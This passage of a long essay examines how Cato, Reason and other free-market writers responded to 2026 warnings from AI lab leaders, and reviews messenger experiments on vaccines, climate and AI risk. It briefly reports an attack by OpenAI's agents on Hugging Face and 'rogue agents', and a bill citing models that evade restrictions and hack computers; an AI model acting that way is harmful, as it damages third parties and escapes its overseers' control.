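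Defensive acceleration may still prepare Buterin's audience for rules. People who spend years on defensive technology are likely to think more about what they are defending against, and his followers have heard from someone they trust that AI is an exception. Ball gave libertarian reasons for a state role in preventing catastrophes and also backed a particular bill, SB 53, so his readers could see what those reasons committed him to. No bill contains Buterin's pause button, and so far nobody in his audience has had to decide whether to vote for one.

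## How Cato and Reason answered the warnings

Vitalik Buterin's readers could adopt his air filters and ignore his pause button, because no bill contained it. Writers at the Cato Institute and Reason had less room to avoid the question, because they comment on bills and public warnings as they appear. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis agreed with him. If unexpected messengers changed organised free-market opinion, the change should show in what Cato and Reason published after that date.

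### Where they started

In 2024 Neil Chilson attacked a model law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in a Reason article titled "The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had written the act and wanted Congress to pass it. The act would have introduced permits for AI developers, hardware monitoring, new liability rules, and a government office with emergency powers.

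In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe (2024), the center's executive director, accused Chilson of three errors. Chilson had claimed that the law would regulate harmless systems such as weather-forecasting models, and Green-Lowe answered this directly by pointing to an explicit exemption. Chilson had also claimed that the law would force every open-source project to track its users. Green-Lowe replied that these projects would pay no application fee and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point concerns tracking users. Chilson's third claim was that the emergency powers would last six months. Green-Lowe wrote that they would lapse after two months without the president's approval, which leaves open how long they would last with it.

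Both sides in this exchange took predictable positions, with a safety group supporting a safety law and a free-market critic objecting to the powers it created. But Chilson's headline already blamed the law on effective altruism, two years before AI company staff made their beliefs a more pressing topic for Reason. Mangu-Ward argued against regulation that year on the grounds that the government was incompetent.

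State control was still a main worry in June 2026, when Reason's *Artificial Intelligence Archives* listed articles on data centres and electricity prices, along with Elizabeth Nolan Brown's "Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?" According to its subtitle, Donald Trump wanted to give the government a little more control and Bernie Sanders a lot. On 6 July, Liz Wolfe titled her daily Reason newsletter *A.I. predictions failing to come true* (2026).

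### Cato doubts the danger

Cato replied on the Monday after Amodei's essay. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, Huddleston (2026) wrote that people had found "better solutions" that balance the risks without "shutting down innovation". Her headline and summary don't mention who made the prediction, so someone who read only those wouldn't learn that the heads of the leading labs shared the concern.

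Rikki Schlott gave more weight to who was endorsing the warnings. *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* (Schlott, 2026), a Cato post of 29 September, quotes her as "pretty libertarian" and suspicious when everyone "all of a sudden" becomes passionate about an issue. On this view, a wave of new endorsements is a reason for more doubt, which is sensible if the endorsers are copying one another. But people also become worried all at once when something alarming happens, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the post.

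In November, Schlott (2026) granted in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, but offered history as a guide, since technology has made lives better. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, had already published a blunter version of this argument. In *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, Marc Hyden listed failed prophecies, including the Mayan calendar's supposed end of the world in 2012 and a forecast he attributed to the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

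History is good evidence against the view that new technology usually does more harm than good. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. Every recorded forecast of extinction has failed, but that would be true however large the danger had been, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Smaller catastrophes do leave a record, so the argument from history works better against fears of AI-assisted attacks that kill thousands. But past technologies couldn't help an amateur design a virus, so their record is weak evidence about that particular fear.

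### Reason's first replies

Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) opened with a jab at Amodei's motives, saying he wanted only to slow his competitors' progress, not stop it. The article said Altman, Hassabis and Musk had agreed with him, and called them "unlikely allies" for Sanders and Democratic senators Ruben Gallego and Jon Ossoff.

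The magazine noticed that the endorsement was surprising, but treated it as help for the wrong side. Executives may want rules that keep bad actors away from their technology, the article argued, but they can't stop legislators from writing much broader ones. Its example was the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security slow or shut down AI systems that the government considers powerful. A reader could accept this argument and still believe that Musk and the other executives are honest and right about the danger.

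The article's objection to Amodei's evaluators was weaker, because he wanted to start with outside groups such as METR, which need no federal agency. He had compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, and the article replied that bank examiners are federal employees and that a neutral federal agency is hard to imagine now. David Sacks's complaint that METR was too close to Anthropic was more relevant to Amodei's proposal.

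Wolfe's newsletter of the same day, Reason's *AI slowdown* (2026), gave the insiders far more space. It quoted Jacob Coxon's resignation message and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Drake Thomas, a safety employee, said he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving. That promise is easy to make while nobody is holding him to it, but it is more specific than anything Musk offered.

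She also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A company about to go public would not normally want its staff to tell investors that its product might kill them, but Sacks argued that customers want predictable models, in which case talk of safety could help sales. Wolfe ended with Sacks's reply and gave no verdict of her own.

The magazine's editors also discussed the warnings that Monday, for nearly 22 minutes of their weekly podcast. According to Reason's description of the episode, Peter Suderman, Mangu-Ward, Nick Gillespie and Matt Welch asked whether to take the companies seriously, and whether regulation would reduce "genuine risks" or only protect dominant firms from competition, which is Yandle's question. They mentioned a June article by Gillespie, whose headline called AI regulation "Stupid—and Self-Serving", and Robby Soave's article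 of 11 September, "AI Doom Is Misguided, Not a Psyop". The day after Soave's article, Sacks used the word "psyop" to describe a push for new regulation. Judging by his headline, Soave had already rejected that explanation and decided that the people who were frightened were sincerely mistaken.

### Petti explains the alarm by a creed

The most developed reply was Matthew Petti's article "The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe", which Reason published on 22 September. Petti asked whether it was weird that the most dramatic warnings came from inside the AI companies, and answered that it was "not a coincidence". He argued that many frontier researchers, like the pessimists who criticise them, hold "an almost religious belief" that superintelligent AI will soon replace humanity.

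Petti took his account of the creed from the philosopher Émile Torres, who groups seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL. One of them is effective altruism, which Petti said had heavily influenced Amodei and OpenAI's leaders. Torres calls the quarrel between the labs and the pessimists a "narcissism of small differences", meaning they fight over details because they agree about nearly everything else.

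If Petti is right, insiders' warnings lose most of their value as evidence, like any opinion that a whole circle shares. Each new warning also makes his theory look stronger. In an invented example, a reader puts the chance that AI seriously threatens humanity at 10%. Without a creed, a senior lab researcher would warn the public 40% of the time if the danger were real and 4% if it weren't, because the warning embarrasses his employer. With a creed, those figures would be 80% and 60%.

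A reader who is sure that insiders share no creed should raise his estimate of the risk to about 53% when he hears the warning. If he instead gives Petti's theory of a creed a 50% chance, his estimate rises only to about 17%. His confidence in the theory rises to about 89%, because a creed would make such warnings common. Each new insider warning therefore seems to confirm that insiders would believe in the danger anyway.

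There is something to the theory. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful lab, so a count of its worried employees doesn't measure what a neutral expert would think. The weakness is timing. In a Fox News interview that Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) reported, Shyam Sankar called the belief a "doomsday cult" that had prophesied the end of humanity since the early 2000s. A belief that old can explain why people in the labs are worried, but not why so many of them spoke out in one week of September 2026, or why Altman went from asking for speed in 2025 to agreeing to a slowdown. Something else must have changed, and a listener who uses the creed to dismiss everything will miss it. (Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which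 sells AI software, so he has an interest too.)

Petti also listed the assumptions he thought the pessimists had to make, including that AI could outcompete people at all kinds of tasks, that AI building better AI would run out of control, that something smarter than people could stay fixed on destructive goals, and that greater intelligence would be enough to overcome human will and the economy. These are the right assumptions to question, but two of the articles he linked in support of his doubts are posts on LessWrong, so some of his objections came from the community that supposedly believed the warnings.

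Petti also objected to what the belief leads to. He wrote that a ban on uncontrolled research would need "tyrannical" enforcement, and would leave AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly" and the public without the means to defend itself. He took his picture of effective altruists' ambitions from *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known people in AI safety. In the happier one, the American government puts all the labs under presidential control and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government. Petti found that dystopian, as most libertarians would. But *AI 2027* is a forecast, so the people who wrote it don't necessarily want the world government it describes.

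Buterin fears the same monopoly and wants the same defensive technology, but he thinks AI might kill everyone. Petti's warning about monopoly is therefore worth taking seriously whether or not one accepts the creed.

### Bills in Congress

In September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Del Schlangen criticized the bill in Reason on 19 November, under the headline that it "would criminalize today's AI for what tomorrow's AI might do".

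His main objection follows from the bill's definitions:

1. The bill defines a "precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six.
2. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them.
3. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.
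4. In announcing the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can already do both.

The bill, as its sponsors describe it, would therefore ban AI that the leading labs already use. Schlangen added that its criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. He also noted that the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which Casar had made his slogan, appears once in the bill without a definition.

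Sanders and Casar might reply that they mean to cover today's best systems because they want a pause. That is a reasonable answer for the labs, but it doesn't justify the word "possess", because a small firm could break the law without building anything, just by downloading a capable open model and running it on its own computers. SB 1047 avoided this problem with its cost thresholds.

Schlangen based his argument on the bill's text, and it holds even if the danger is real. He cited METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research, and asked whether a doubling would count as "greatly" accelerating research. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. Libertarian writers would find that bill harder to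 oppose than Sanders's, because Amodei had written that self-improvement should proceed "very carefully, if at all", and because they could not dismiss it as a plan for a new Cabinet department.

Petti wrote in Reason on the same day about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Trump administration had considered banning American companies from running Chinese models of this kind after the start-up Moonshot AI released its Kimi model in July. Petti said a coalition of China hawks on the right and AI safety activists on the left wanted to end the freedom to use open-weight models, and he compared them to the officials who treated encryption software as a weapon in the 1990s.

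Here Amodei appears to be as much a business rival as a believer. Petti reported that Amodei had denied pushing for the ban but had called open-weight models potentially riskier, because nobody can withdraw them after release, and had asked for mandatory testing before any release. Anthropic charges for access to models on its own servers, so free alternatives compete with it. It began selling shares to the public that same day. This comes close to Yandle's coalition. The opposing coalition also had a stake, since Nvidia, which pushed hard to keep open models legal, sells the chips that people run them on.

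Amodei is right that a developer can't recall a downloaded model, even if his motive is suspect. Free-market writers who want open models need to say what should happen if one turns out to be dangerous. Buterin's answer was liability for users and lighter duties for developers who give up control.

### What moved

The table shows each piece's main answer to the warnings and whether the piece names the insiders who gave them. For the Cato items, the middle column describes the headline and summary or featured quotation.

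| Piece | Insiders named | Main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Huddleston, September | None | The risk is doubtful |
| Reason on the executives, September | Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk | The state is worse, with a jab at motive |
| Reason's newsletter, September | The same four, with Coxon, Hubinger and Thomas | None of Wolfe's own; Sacks's charge of self-interest comes last |
| Reason's podcast, September | "Leading" AI companies | Open question about motive |
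| Reason, Petti, September | Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei | Shared ideology, and the danger of monopoly |
| Schlott, September | None | The rush to regulate is worse |
| Schlott, November | None | The risk is doubtful, judging by history |
| Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* | None | Light regulation is acceptable |
| Reason, Schlangen, November | None as a witness; METR as evidence | The state is worse |
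| Reason, Petti, November | Amodei | The state is worse, and rivals may gain |

The clearest shift in policy came in Juan Londoño's post of 13 November. He wrote that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed AI rules, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. He saw a "unique opportunity" for light-touch regulation that "addresses core concerns" without sacrificing innovation. His summary doesn't name those concerns, so they may not include catastrophe. Still, he was recommending a kind of AI law, whereas a Cato colleague had earlier warned about the rush to regulate.

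The elections explain this better than Amodei or Musk do, since Londoño gave Congress and the veto as his reasons. Someone who would prefer no federal law can sensibly back a mild one when a strict one becomes more likely. If he thinks the strict law would do three times as much harm and has a 50% chance of passing under the next president, the expected harm from waiting is one and a half times that of accepting the mild law now. This assumes the mild law would prevent the strict one. He can reach this conclusion without being more worried about AI than before.

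The move is small, and Londoño and Schlott may simply disagree. Cato published Schlott's argument that history is reassuring on the same day as Londoño's post.

Reason's coverage probably changed because of incidents. Wolfe wrote about failed predictions in July and about swarms of rogue agents by 4 September, before Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Her subject changed because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, the kind of event a sceptic can check without trusting anyone's sincerity. Still, none of the three September replies that named the executives concluded that Congress should pass a frontier AI law.

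Musk and Amodei could still have influenced Cato's Londoño indirectly. Schlangen described a national AI backlash that was already shaping policy for the next Congress. If the labs' warnings fed that backlash by frightening voters and politicians, they helped create the pressure Londoño was responding to, without having to persuade him. The published record doesn't show how much of the backlash came from those warnings and how much from job losses, data centres and the Hugging Face attack.

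### Outside the two outlets

Cato and Reason don't speak for all libertarians. Both employ people to argue against regulation, and neither publishes everything its staff believe. Dean Ball, writing as a libertarian, criticised libertarians who deny catastrophic risk. Stout, on Truth on the Market, argued with Ball over which precautions to take. Adam Thierer of R Street objected to Amodei's plan without questioning his sincerity, telling Reason that controlling a technology worldwide was a matter of power politics "no matter how well-intentioned the efforts may be".

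Conservative outlets were harsher about the messengers. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argued that a slowdown could protect established companies, and that leaving an AI company to issue apocalyptic warnings "hardly guarantees exile" because alarm had become a route to celebrity and political influence. If quitting a lab brings fame, it is weaker evidence that the person believes the warning. As evidence, the column cited Coxon's planned appearance at an event with Sanders and Steve Bannon, though it also reported that he had withdrawn.

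The same column recalled that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam, and that civilisation survived. Nobody at OpenAI had cited the end of civilisation as the reason, so the episode shows overcaution about spam but is little evidence about extinction. The column did ask Coxon which decisions endangered people, what evidence shows it, and which safeguards would help. Sceptical readers most need those answers, and an insider who could provide them in detail would give free-market readers something to judge besides his character.

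## What experiments and polls show about unexpected messengers

Experiments can show whether hearing Elon Musk or Dario Amodei makes ordinary small-government voters a little more worried about AI, which articles from Cato and Reason can't. Researchers show a message to some people but not others, then compare the two groups. Most of the useful experiments are about COVID vaccines and climate change. Many American conservatives distrusted the official advice on both subjects, so researchers tried to reach them through people they were more likely to believe.

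### Donald Trump recommends a vaccine

Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, reported a trial that reached about 6 million people. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 showing a 27-second YouTube advertisement in US counties with COVID-19 vaccination rates below 50%. It combined a clip of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News with a local news report that he had taken it. Trump had done little to publicize his support for the vaccine since leaving office, so many viewers probably didn't expect the message.

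The researchers randomly chose which counties got the advertisement and compared official vaccination counts there with those in similar counties that didn't. On average, about 103 more people had a first dose in each county that got the advertisement. That is about 104,000 people across 1,014 counties, at a cost of roughly $1 each. A Swedish trial that paid people to get vaccinated spent $24 for each extra vaccination.

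The increase could easily be due to chance, though. If the advertisement had done nothing, a gain at least that large would still have turned up about one time in ten, and social scientists usually want that chance to be less than one in twenty. When Larsen and colleagues measured vaccination rates instead of counts and gave large counties more weight, the result lost what statistical significance it had. At the low end of the range they considered plausible, each extra vaccination cost about $59.

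The advertisement seemed to work best where Trump was popular but not overwhelmingly so. Counties where he had won less than 69.4% of the vote in 2016, the median for the trial, gained about 259 more vaccinations each than counties where he had won more. One possible reason is that in the most conservative places, neighbours' disapproval of the vaccine outweighed Trump's advice. His crowds booed him that autumn when he recommended it. If the same happens with AI, a libertarian who endorsed AI warnings or rules would have least effect on people whose friends and colleagues are nearly all libertarians, such as the staff of a free-market think tank.

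People in the comparison counties saw no advertisement, so the trial can't separate the effect of Trump from that of his message. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that any well-made advertisement might have worked just as well.

A better comparison keeps the vaccine the same and changes who recommends it. Sophia Pink and colleagues did roughly this in a 2021 survey of 1,480 unvaccinated Americans. Republicans who saw Republican leaders endorse the vaccine reported intentions to get vaccinated about 7% higher than those who saw Democratic leaders endorse it, and about 6% higher than a control group.

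Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of either Trump or a public health expert. Those who saw Trump were 85% more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they meant to get vaccinated. This ratio doesn't show how many voters changed their answer. The videos also differed in content as well as messenger, because the expert gave facts and Trump made political claims.

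*Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* reports weaker results from a randomised trial among unvaccinated people in April 2021, with mixed evidence that a recommendation from Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. Half of American adults had received a vaccination by then, so those who remained were more hesitant, and they had already heard months of political argument. Messengers probably have less influence after people have taken sides.

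### When endorsements backfire

The most discouraging results come from *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which reports ten survey experiments run between 2020 and 2022 with 85,191 respondents. In October 2020, the researchers asked people whether they would take a safe and effective vaccine if one became available, and about two thirds said they would. When the question mentioned that Trump had endorsed the vaccine, the share fell by 9 percentage points. Strong Republicans became somewhat more willing to take it, but Democrats became much less willing. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

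By spring 2021 the researchers were questioning 7,249 people who had chosen not to get vaccinated or hadn't got round to it, and no endorser clearly increased their intention to get vaccinated. Joe Biden's endorsement lowered intentions by about 10 points and Barack Obama's by about 11, even though some of these people were Democrats.

Plain information did better. In autumn 2022, the researchers told some people who hadn't had a booster that doctors expected another winter surge and that boosters protected against severe disease. Their intention to get one rose by more than eight points, by similar amounts in both parties. Other respondents became six points more likely to support a mask policy after learning that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended it. The CDC's recommendation is also an endorsement, so endorsements and guidance overlap more than the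 researchers' categories suggest.

These experiments are stronger evidence against the effectiveness of political endorsements in general than of unexpected ones. Biden's support for his own government's vaccination campaign was expected, and Trump's October 2020 endorsement wasn't very surprising either, since his administration was paying to develop the vaccines. Trump's spring 2021 endorsement is a better test, and it didn't raise vaccination intentions on average.

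A divisive endorser can also lose as many people on one side as he gains on the other. Musk endorsed California's SB 1047 while he was campaigning for Trump, and Democrats controlled the state's legislature and governor's office. If Democrats reacted to him as they had to Trump's vaccine endorsement, his post could have lost the bill some Democratic support while winning over Republicans, who had few votes in the legislature.

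### Conservatives speak about climate change

*Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) came closer to isolating the messenger's effect. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, all 1,341 participants read a statement denying climate change and then a correction that cited the scientific consensus. The researchers randomly attributed the correction to Republicans, Democrats or non-partisan climate scientists. Republicans were the most persuasive overall, and this held across party lines. Applied to AI, the result suggests that a free-market figure could be more persuasive than a computer scientist making the same argument.

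On the politics blog The Monkey Cage, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) explained this by saying that such a stance is rare for Republicans and may hurt them. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, called for action on climate change and lost his seat in a 2010 primary. A voter who knows that can see that Inglis wasn't helping his career. None of the tech-libertarians who warned about AI has suffered such a visible setback, and Dean Ball's next job was at OpenAI.

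Inglis later appeared in a field experiment by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues, which The Journalist's Resource described in 2021. The researchers showed online videos about climate change in randomly chosen ZIP codes in two competitive congressional districts, one near St Louis and one near Atlanta. The other speakers were a retired Air Force general, an evangelical academic, and Jerry Taylor, the president of the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Taylor is the closest example in this research of a libertarian convert. He spent many years at the Cato Institute, where he argued against climate policy, before he changed his mind.

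After a month, in which people in the chosen areas saw about seven videos each, 40% of Republicans there said global warming was real, compared with 33% of Republicans elsewhere. The share who thought humans cause it was 29%, compared with 19%, and the share who thought it would harm future generations was 41%, compared with 25%. Most advertising has much smaller effects. But the final survey included only 540 Republicans. If they divided about evenly between the two groups, chance alone could produce a seven-point gap, though it is very unlikely to produce a sixteen-point gap.

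The videos also moved Democrats, by six points on whether global warming is real and nine on whether humans cause it. The researchers had chosen the speakers to appeal to Republicans, so similar gains among Democrats suggest that much of the effect came from what the speakers said. As in the Trump trial, the control group saw no videos, so the experiment can't show how well the same script would have worked with an ordinary scientist. The researchers also couldn't say how long the change lasted, or whether the videos would work in heavily Republican districts. They tested the campaign as a whole, so there is no separate result for Taylor.

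*The Journalist's Resource* and *UConn Today* both presented these findings as good news for trusted messengers. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) describes a less encouraging survey experiment on COVID, climate change and vaccines, in which some people read an ordinary correction and others read one that cited a scientific consensus. Consensus corrections endorsed by the reader's own party worked no better than the ordinary correction. Readers found endorsers from the other party less credible, and those endorsements could backfire. An unexpected messenger may therefore seem effective compared with no message but add little to a clear statement of the facts.

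### A Harvard audience hears about extinction

None of these experiments was about AI. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, chaired the event and put counterarguments to him. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

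Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of them gave the same answer as before. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could jump from one range to the next when a few people near the middle changed their answers.

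The people who knew least moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

| How much they had heard about the risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

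The bottom row represents only two people changing their minds. Still, the pattern fits the vaccine trial of April 2021, in which people who had already heard the arguments were hard to persuade. Free-market investors and think-tank writers have been arguing about AI since at least 2023, so they resemble the people in the bottom rows more than those in the top one. A small-government voter who has never thought about the subject is more likely to be persuaded.

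The survey doesn't show how much of the change was due to Soares. People who come to a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not a cross-section of the public. Before the talk, their median estimate was 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. (In the Harvard version, people were told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers.) There was no control group that heard nothing, or heard the same case from someone else. Some people may have reported more worry because they had just heard for an hour that they should be worried. Soares also helped write the study.

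Soares was also a very predictable messenger, since he runs an institute that has warned about AI for two decades. To test an unexpected messenger, researchers could give everyone the same written argument but show half of them Vitalik Buterin's name and half a Democratic senator's. Detecting a five-point difference between the two names with the usual reliability would take about 1,600 libertarians per name. If one American in ten leans libertarian, researchers would have to screen about 32,000 people. That would be expensive but possible, since several waves of the vaccine surveys by Baxter-King and colleagues had 30,000 respondents each.

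### What carries over from vaccines and climate

Some of the evidence probably applies to AI. Information helped people in both parties, so a messenger who explains himself at length, as Ball does, is probably more persuasive than one who posts "Dario is right". Endorsers from the other party were unpersuasive on several subjects, so Bernie Sanders's warnings are unlikely to change free-market listeners' minds.

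Trump's effect on Republicans is harder to apply to libertarians. Whether Republicans suspected his motives may have mattered little. They may have listened because his view surprised them, or because he led their party and they usually follow him. In the spring of 2021, 39% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice about the vaccine, slightly more than trusted their own doctors, according to Larsen and colleagues. Libertarians have no leader with such a following, and many would not want one. Buterin or Ball could persuade them only by surprise and argument. Musk might also get some loyalty, at least from his admirers.

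The vaccine and climate researchers could also build their messages on a scientific consensus. AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI, so a messenger can't tell a sceptic that the experts have settled the question. He has to explain to listeners why he sides with one group of experts.

The biggest difference from the AI case is what the messenger asks for. Trump asked his supporters to accept a free injection, and the speakers in the climate videos asked viewers to believe some facts. A tech-libertarian who endorses frontier AI rules asks people to accept new state powers over private companies. Goldberg and colleagues noted that changing people's basic beliefs about climate doesn't always change which policies they support. The gap between belief and policy support is likely to be wider among libertarians, who often object to the policy and not the facts.

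*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of Americans and found that people were more likely to support slowing or banning AI if they thought it was riskier or if they trusted the government, and less likely if they trusted AI companies. A tech-libertarian who warns about AI can make it seem riskier to other libertarians, but he can't easily make them trust the government, which he probably doesn't trust himself.

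### Messengers gain and lose standing

Fauci's name raised intentions to get vaccinated in October 2020. Six months later it had a slightly negative effect, too small to distinguish from zero. Trump had turned against him in the meantime, but the experiments can't show how much of the change was due to politics, because everyone was unvaccinated in 2020 and only the reluctant still were in 2021. Among unvaccinated Republicans, the share with a great deal of confidence in their own doctor's advice on the vaccine fell from 35% in the spring of 2021 to 23% by late summer, perhaps partly because those who trusted their doctors got vaccinated and left the group.

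Musk's standing changed even more. His company Tesla had sold well to environmentally minded Democrats before he took up right-wing politics. In 2025 Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues at Yale compared Tesla's sales in Democratic and Republican counties to estimate how many sales it lost as a result. They concluded that Tesla would have sold at least a million more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025 without his partisan activities.

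The figure shows how quickly people can stop wanting anything to do with a celebrity, although someone can refuse to drive a Tesla and still think Musk knows about AI. Musk endorsed SB 1047 in the middle of that period, while he was gaining credibility with the right and losing it with the Democrats whose votes the bill needed. An old poll may therefore lead people to choose the wrong messenger.

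### Most Republican voters already agree

Campaigners often cite the public's support for AI safety rules. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours podcaster, said that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep such rules even if they slowed development. He didn't name the survey, but the figures appear to come from a spring 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security non-profit. In it, 80% of Americans, and 79% of Republicans, preferred keeping rules for "AI safety and data security" to developing AI as fast as possible.

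If so, the figure predates the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face by more than a year, and support may have grown since. But the question also covered data security, which many people care about for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. A Republican who wants companies to protect his medical records could have given the same answer as one who fears extinction. The question was also about keeping rules, which is easier to accept than creating an agency.

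Support for regulation among Republican local officials also grew before any of the tech-libertarians backed a bill. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected local officials in both 2022 and 2023. The share of Republicans who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, and the share of Democrats from 75% to 84%.

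OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the second took place in May and June 2023, around the time of Sam Altman's Senate testimony and the extinction statement. The signers may have influenced some of these officials, but ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, because officials could try it themselves. Officials in both parties expected similar benefits and harms from AI, but they disagreed more about what the government should do. A Republican official who already expects harm from AI doesn't need another warning, whoever gives it, but he might need a remedy he can accept.

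In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose a proposal that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than one that put innovation first. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Being on the left or the right made no difference to which proposals people preferred.

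This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI rules, but it doesn't show what libertarians think. Someone who wants low taxes, legal drugs and no licensing board doesn't fit on a left-right scale. If one in ten Americans leans libertarian, the American sample included about 200 of them, and any percentage for a group that small could be off by seven points either way. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the results don't show what people think of frontier AI rules either. People who were well educated, well paid, and in managerial or professional jobs, the group most like Silicon Valley investors, also cared less about putting safety first than other people did.

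Trust in technology companies and trust in government both affected support for regulation among the Americans Bullock and colleagues studied, but neither did in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey. The different questions probably explain some of this. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", which almost anyone can agree with. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI down or banning some of it, so people had to decide whom they trusted to do that.

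### Who is left to persuade

If four fifths of Republicans already want AI safety rules, a tech-libertarian who converts another few per cent changes little. He might do more by making Republicans care about the issue. Wiblin thought AI was only the fourth or fifth most important driver of the backlash in the 2026 elections, so many voters who want rules are probably voting on other issues.

The people who can block a law are a smaller group and harder to reach. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so an AI bill would need four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. Overriding a presidential veto would take eleven Republicans in the Senate and up to forty in the House. California's Democrats split over SB 1047, so an AI bill would probably need more Republicans than this.

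Some Republican senators, including Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, were already pushing for action. Other Republican senators hear from donors, investors and free-market think tanks, who are quick to discount an endorsement. No experiment has tested what would persuade a senator. Wiblin guesses that changing Trump's mind, or finding enough votes to override him, would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

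Trump would be a more surprising messenger for AI rules than any tech-libertarian. The vaccine trials suggest that he would persuade some Republican voters and put off some Democrats, but these effects would hardly matter because he could sign the bill.
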